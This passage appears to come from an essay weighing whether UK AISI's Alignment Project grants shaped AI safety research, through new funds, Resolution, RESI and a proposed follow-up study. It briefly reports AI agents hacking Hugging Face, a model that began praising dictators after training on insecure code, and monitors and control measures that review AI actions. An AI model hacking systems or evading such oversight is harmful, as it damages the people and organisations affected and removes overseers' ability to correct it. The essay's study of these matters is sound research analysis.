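AISI's call is not among the works listed in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, although successors might be expected to cite the call if it had established the category. The document names three inspirations for the new fund: a Google DeepMind paper, the plan for ARIA's Scaling Trust programme and the foundation's own report on multi-agent risks. It then lists earlier work going back to a 1986 publication by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The foundation uses a similar term, "system-level, multi-agent lens", rather than AISI's "systemic safety".

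The list of influences also counts against AISI as a cause. Three of the funders already had research or programmes of their own to build on, and each could have arrived at the subject without reading a British call for proposals. (Google DeepMind presents multi-agent safety as "a new area of research", forty years after the earliest work on the foundation's list. AISI was evidently not the only funder to overstate the novelty of its subject.)

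AISI may have influenced the form of the new fund more than its content. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA had been partners in the Alignment Project since July 2025. Like the Alignment Project, the multi-agent fund combines a British government agency, an AI company and philanthropies in a single international call. Its upper tier has a ceiling of $1 million, similar to the Alignment Project's £1 million. But coalitions of this kind existed before AISI, so the resemblance is weak evidence of AISI's influence.

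### How far the alignment labels spread

It is difficult to test whether other people adopted the Alignment Project's eleven headings, because most were already established names. Researchers will keep using the term "game theory", for example, whatever happens to AISI or alignment research. Better evidence comes from the narrower labels that AISI promoted within the agenda, such as asymptotic guarantees, and from the two goals of alignment and control.

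*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues who is working on what in the field. Its *Theory* section lists "asymptotic guarantees" (proofs that a training method becomes safe in the limit) as a separate agenda and defines it much as AISI does. The definition names complexity theory, game theory and learning theory as tools, and all three appear in AISI's headings.

This is the best evidence that outsiders recognised something AISI had promoted as a distinct line of work, but it is modest. The entry lists four of the 65 papers in the theory section, the same number as the smallest of the other eight agendas. Catalogues of this sort also have a low threshold for inclusion, because they are meant to cover small programmes that readers might otherwise miss.

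The dates also rule out the grants as an explanation for the entry, because the review covers 2025 and AISI announced the Alignment Project's winners in February 2026. A more likely source is the work of AISI's alignment team, which was already publishing theorems of this kind before the call opened. Those publications show that a government laboratory can get a research programme noticed by doing the research, which is different from establishing a category through grants.

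AI control is far better known, and developers now use it. In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving recalled that no developer had control protections in place when AISI began its research, so researchers had to invent a defence and then attack it themselves. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both since deployed monitors that review their AI systems' actions after they have taken place.

Money for control research also came from elsewhere. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. The Alignment Project was worth roughly the same amount, spread across sixty projects and eleven areas, and AISI had not yet announced any winners. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Control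 is a recognised category, but it would almost certainly have become one without AISI's grants.

### The second round that AISI did not run

Some projects funded by the Alignment Project will continue until early 2028, so nobody can yet know whether their leads will keep working on alignment once the grants end.

In March 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI had closed applications and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, without giving a reason. It expects to run further grant programmes for academics but has not announced whether they will use the same research areas.

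For a new research area, the second funding round can matter more than the first. An economist who hears about alignment from a colleague with a grant is a good candidate for the next call, if there is one. Over 700 applicants had also written proposals and won nothing. Many of them could presumably have improved their proposals, and those from outside the field had few other funders to turn to. Regular rounds also give heads of department some reason to hire in the area, which a single round does not.

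### Resolution

Some of the people who ran the Alignment Project have since founded an alignment non-profit. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave the institute for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start the non-profit, while continuing to advise AISI. In June 2026 he launched it with two AISI colleagues, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, and researchers from Timaeus, another alignment non-profit. They first called it Sequent, then Resolution. More of AISI's alignment researchers are joining, and the founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

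Resolution's founders hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that they got more than that from a single funder, six weeks after the first conversation. Of the grant, $108 million is guaranteed, and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The guaranteed part is about three times the value of the Alignment Project.

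If AISI's list of research areas had become the accepted way to divide up the subject, its former staff would be the most likely to keep using it. The table compares the areas Resolution named at its launch with the closest headings from 2025.

| Resolution's area | What it includes | Nearest AISI heading |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate and related methods; Scientist AI | Computational complexity theory; probabilistic methods |
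| Learning theory | Theories of how neural networks learn | Learning theory |
| Heuristic arguments | What models know; estimating rare behaviour | Probabilistic methods |
| Game theory | Mechanism design; theory of ideal agents | Economic theory and game theory |
| Personas | Traits that tend to occur together in a model | None |

Four of the five areas have a clear counterpart, so much of the content carried over, but the arrangement changed. Scalable oversight, which AISI had spread across at least seven pages, now has its own heading, and complexity theory has become one of its tools. Resolution is hiring people who mostly know the field already, so it has less need than AISI did for headings that outsiders would recognise.

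Personas are the clearest addition. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Irving compared them to political opinions. Someone who knows a voter's view on one issue can often guess their views on several others, even when the issues are logically unrelated. Language models seem to pick up similar patterns from human writing. In one well-known experiment, a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. Resolution hopes to find such structure early in a model's training and preserve the good parts as the model becomes more capable. Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* warns that intervening on one trait might accidentally hide bad behaviour elsewhere.

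Several of AISI's areas are not listed separately on the new list, including cognitive science, cryptography and benchmark design. Cognitive science is the most awkward omission for the defender's case, because its page was one of AISI's most direct appeals to people outside computer science. Psychologists who won grants may find that the best-funded organisation to come out of the scheme has no separate area for their field.

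The list is also unstable. When Irving described Resolution's initial areas to 80,000 Hours, he named learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Game theory and heuristic arguments were no longer separate areas, and philosophy had been added. Resolution expects the final set to depend on which research directors it can recruit. This suggests that the headings are working labels, which the founders revise as people join and leave.

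Resolution counts as uptake by others in the literal sense, because AISI no longer employs its founders. But when people take their own ideas to a new employer, the ideas survive without necessarily spreading. The Timaeus half of the founding team is more relevant to whether the ideas spread, because its members had pursued their work independently of AISI. They study singular learning theory, which uses the geometry of a network's errors to study what the network has learned. The founders cite their experience of working together across the two teams as one of the main reasons for the merger.

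Outsiders have not generally traced the areas back to the call. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed Resolution's areas in his newsletter *Import AI 461* as the new organisation's own bets. He mentioned that some of its founders came from AISI's alignment team, but not that the team had published a similar list a year earlier, although Anthropic had been a partner in the fund.

Resolution may also do less for the field than its budget suggests. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had been a bet on building a field, and that Resolution was shifting towards having AI systems do part of the research. The founders plan to hire experienced people and don't currently intend to train beginners who need a lot of mentoring. They acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations. In Frickel and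 Gross's terms, Resolution offers jobs and prestige but little opportunity to recruit newcomers, though it does have a small budget for grants to others.

The move also hurts AISI's grant holders. AISI had offered them an expert from its alignment team to discuss ideas with throughout their projects. A newcomer from economics would have needed that help most, and some of the people best able to give it have now left. AISI may have found replacements, since it was still recruiting for the team in October, but it advertised for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents, which sounds closer to control than to the theory of debate.

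### An institute built on cryptography

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the fund's seven advisers, co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Her co-founders are Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start RESI.

RESI takes its model from the history of encryption. People once designed a code, waited for someone to break it, repaired it and waited again. Cryptographers escaped this cycle by defining exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, then building systems that provably met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI aims to do the same for advanced AI, because testing can reveal failures but can't establish that a whole class of failure is absent.

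The institute's possible first topics include verification and delegation, incentives and strategic behaviour, and cryptographic mechanisms for AI safety. These are close to AISI's pages on complexity theory, economics and cryptography, and to Goldwasser's work over the past forty years. She co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The theory of debate descends from that research, so if either institute borrowed from the other, it was more likely AISI.

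RESI also has its own label, "safe by design". When explaining how it differs from other efforts, it lists alignment training and control among the kinds of work it complements. Supporters of the calls could cite RESI as a sign that theoretical safety research now attracts famous scientists and new institutions, but it is much weaker evidence that those scientists see themselves as working in a category that AISI defined.

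### Why sequence does not show cause

In July 2025 AISI announced that researchers were underrating theory. A year later, two new institutes were devoted largely to theory, and one of them had $160 million. A defender of the argument could credit AISI's announcement for the new institutes, though the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

The same reasoning would suggest that staff departures ended the Alignment Project's second round. That round seemed to be coming in March 2026. In June several of the people who had run the first round launched a new organisation, and by August the second round was no longer going ahead. Their departure may have been the cause, but the order of events would have been the same if AISI had dropped the round for budgetary reasons or to see first what the initial sixty projects achieved.

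Resolution's success has at least three explanations that don't involve the call. The simplest is that its founders would have done this work anyway. Irving co-wrote the first paper on debate in 2018, five years before AISI existed, and the Timaeus researchers had their own programme.

A second is that AI systems became good at mathematics. Resolution argues that theory is now worth much more investment because models can help with it, and gives the recent disproof of one of Paul Erdős's famous conjectures as an example. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory is attractive because a proof is either correct or not, so researchers can check a machine's work and train it on the result. A new idea for an experiment has no such test. RESI also plans to use AI throughout its research. AI's progress in mathematics would have made theory more attractive to funders in 2026 even if AISI had never published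 an agenda.

Philanthropy is also growing. Resolution describes a funding system that is expanding quickly, led by Coefficient Giving, with possible large new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing. When a funder has far more to give away than before, many areas grow at once, whether or not a government has named them.

AISI's staff and advisers may also simply have been good at predicting where the field was heading. People who help choose a list of promising topics and then work on them will make the list look influential.

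There is some evidence on the other side. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that when he left Google DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. His years at the institute convinced him that independent organisations could do far more than he had thought. Without AISI, he might not have founded one. Resolution also introduces its team by mentioning that they ran the Alignment Project, which suggests that the fund gave them a reputation, and it must have introduced them to many theorists. I find this the most convincing account of how AISI influenced anything that came later, but that influence came mostly from the institute employing these people and only partly from the call.

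### What the rejected applicants could show

Better evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them. AISI's panel assessed 101 full applications to the Alignment Project, and 60 won grants. The proposals just above the cutoff were probably about as good as those just below it, so the two groups of applicants should have had similar prospects apart from the money. If the narrow winners are much more likely to be working on alignment in 2028, the grants are probably the reason. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study subjects such as scholarships and elections.

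A follow-up would need only a few facts about each applicant: whether they carried out the project, who paid for it, what they published over the next few years, and whether they used AISI's terms to describe it. AISI could begin now with the systemic grants, because the first twenty projects should have finished. Only AISI has the names and scores, and it does not appear to have published such a follow-up.

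The small numbers would limit what anyone could learn. A researcher might compare the 20 winners closest to the funding cutoff with the 20 closest unsuccessful applicants, and find that 80% of the winners but only 50% of the others are still working in alignment after two years. The margin of error on that gap of 30 percentage points would be about 28 points either way, so the real effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 60 points. Including everyone on the shortlist would narrow the margin, but it would also bring in the panel's clear favourites, who might have done better than the others even without a grant.

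Comparing funded and unfunded applicants on the Alignment Project's shortlist would also miss much of what a defender of the argument cares about, because it would measure the effect of the money but not of the call. The unfunded applicants had also read the agenda and improved their plans with help from AISI's staff. If that was enough to turn a cryptographer into an alignment researcher, the two groups would look alike, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that AISI had achieved nothing.

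To detect an effect of the call itself, a researcher would have to look at people who never applied. AISI named economics and cognitive science in its agenda, but not sociology. If economists' papers on alignment tripled after July 2025 while sociologists' only doubled, the call might explain the difference. The researcher would first need to check that alignment papers had been growing at the same rate in both disciplines before the call, since AISI may have picked economics because economists were already becoming interested.
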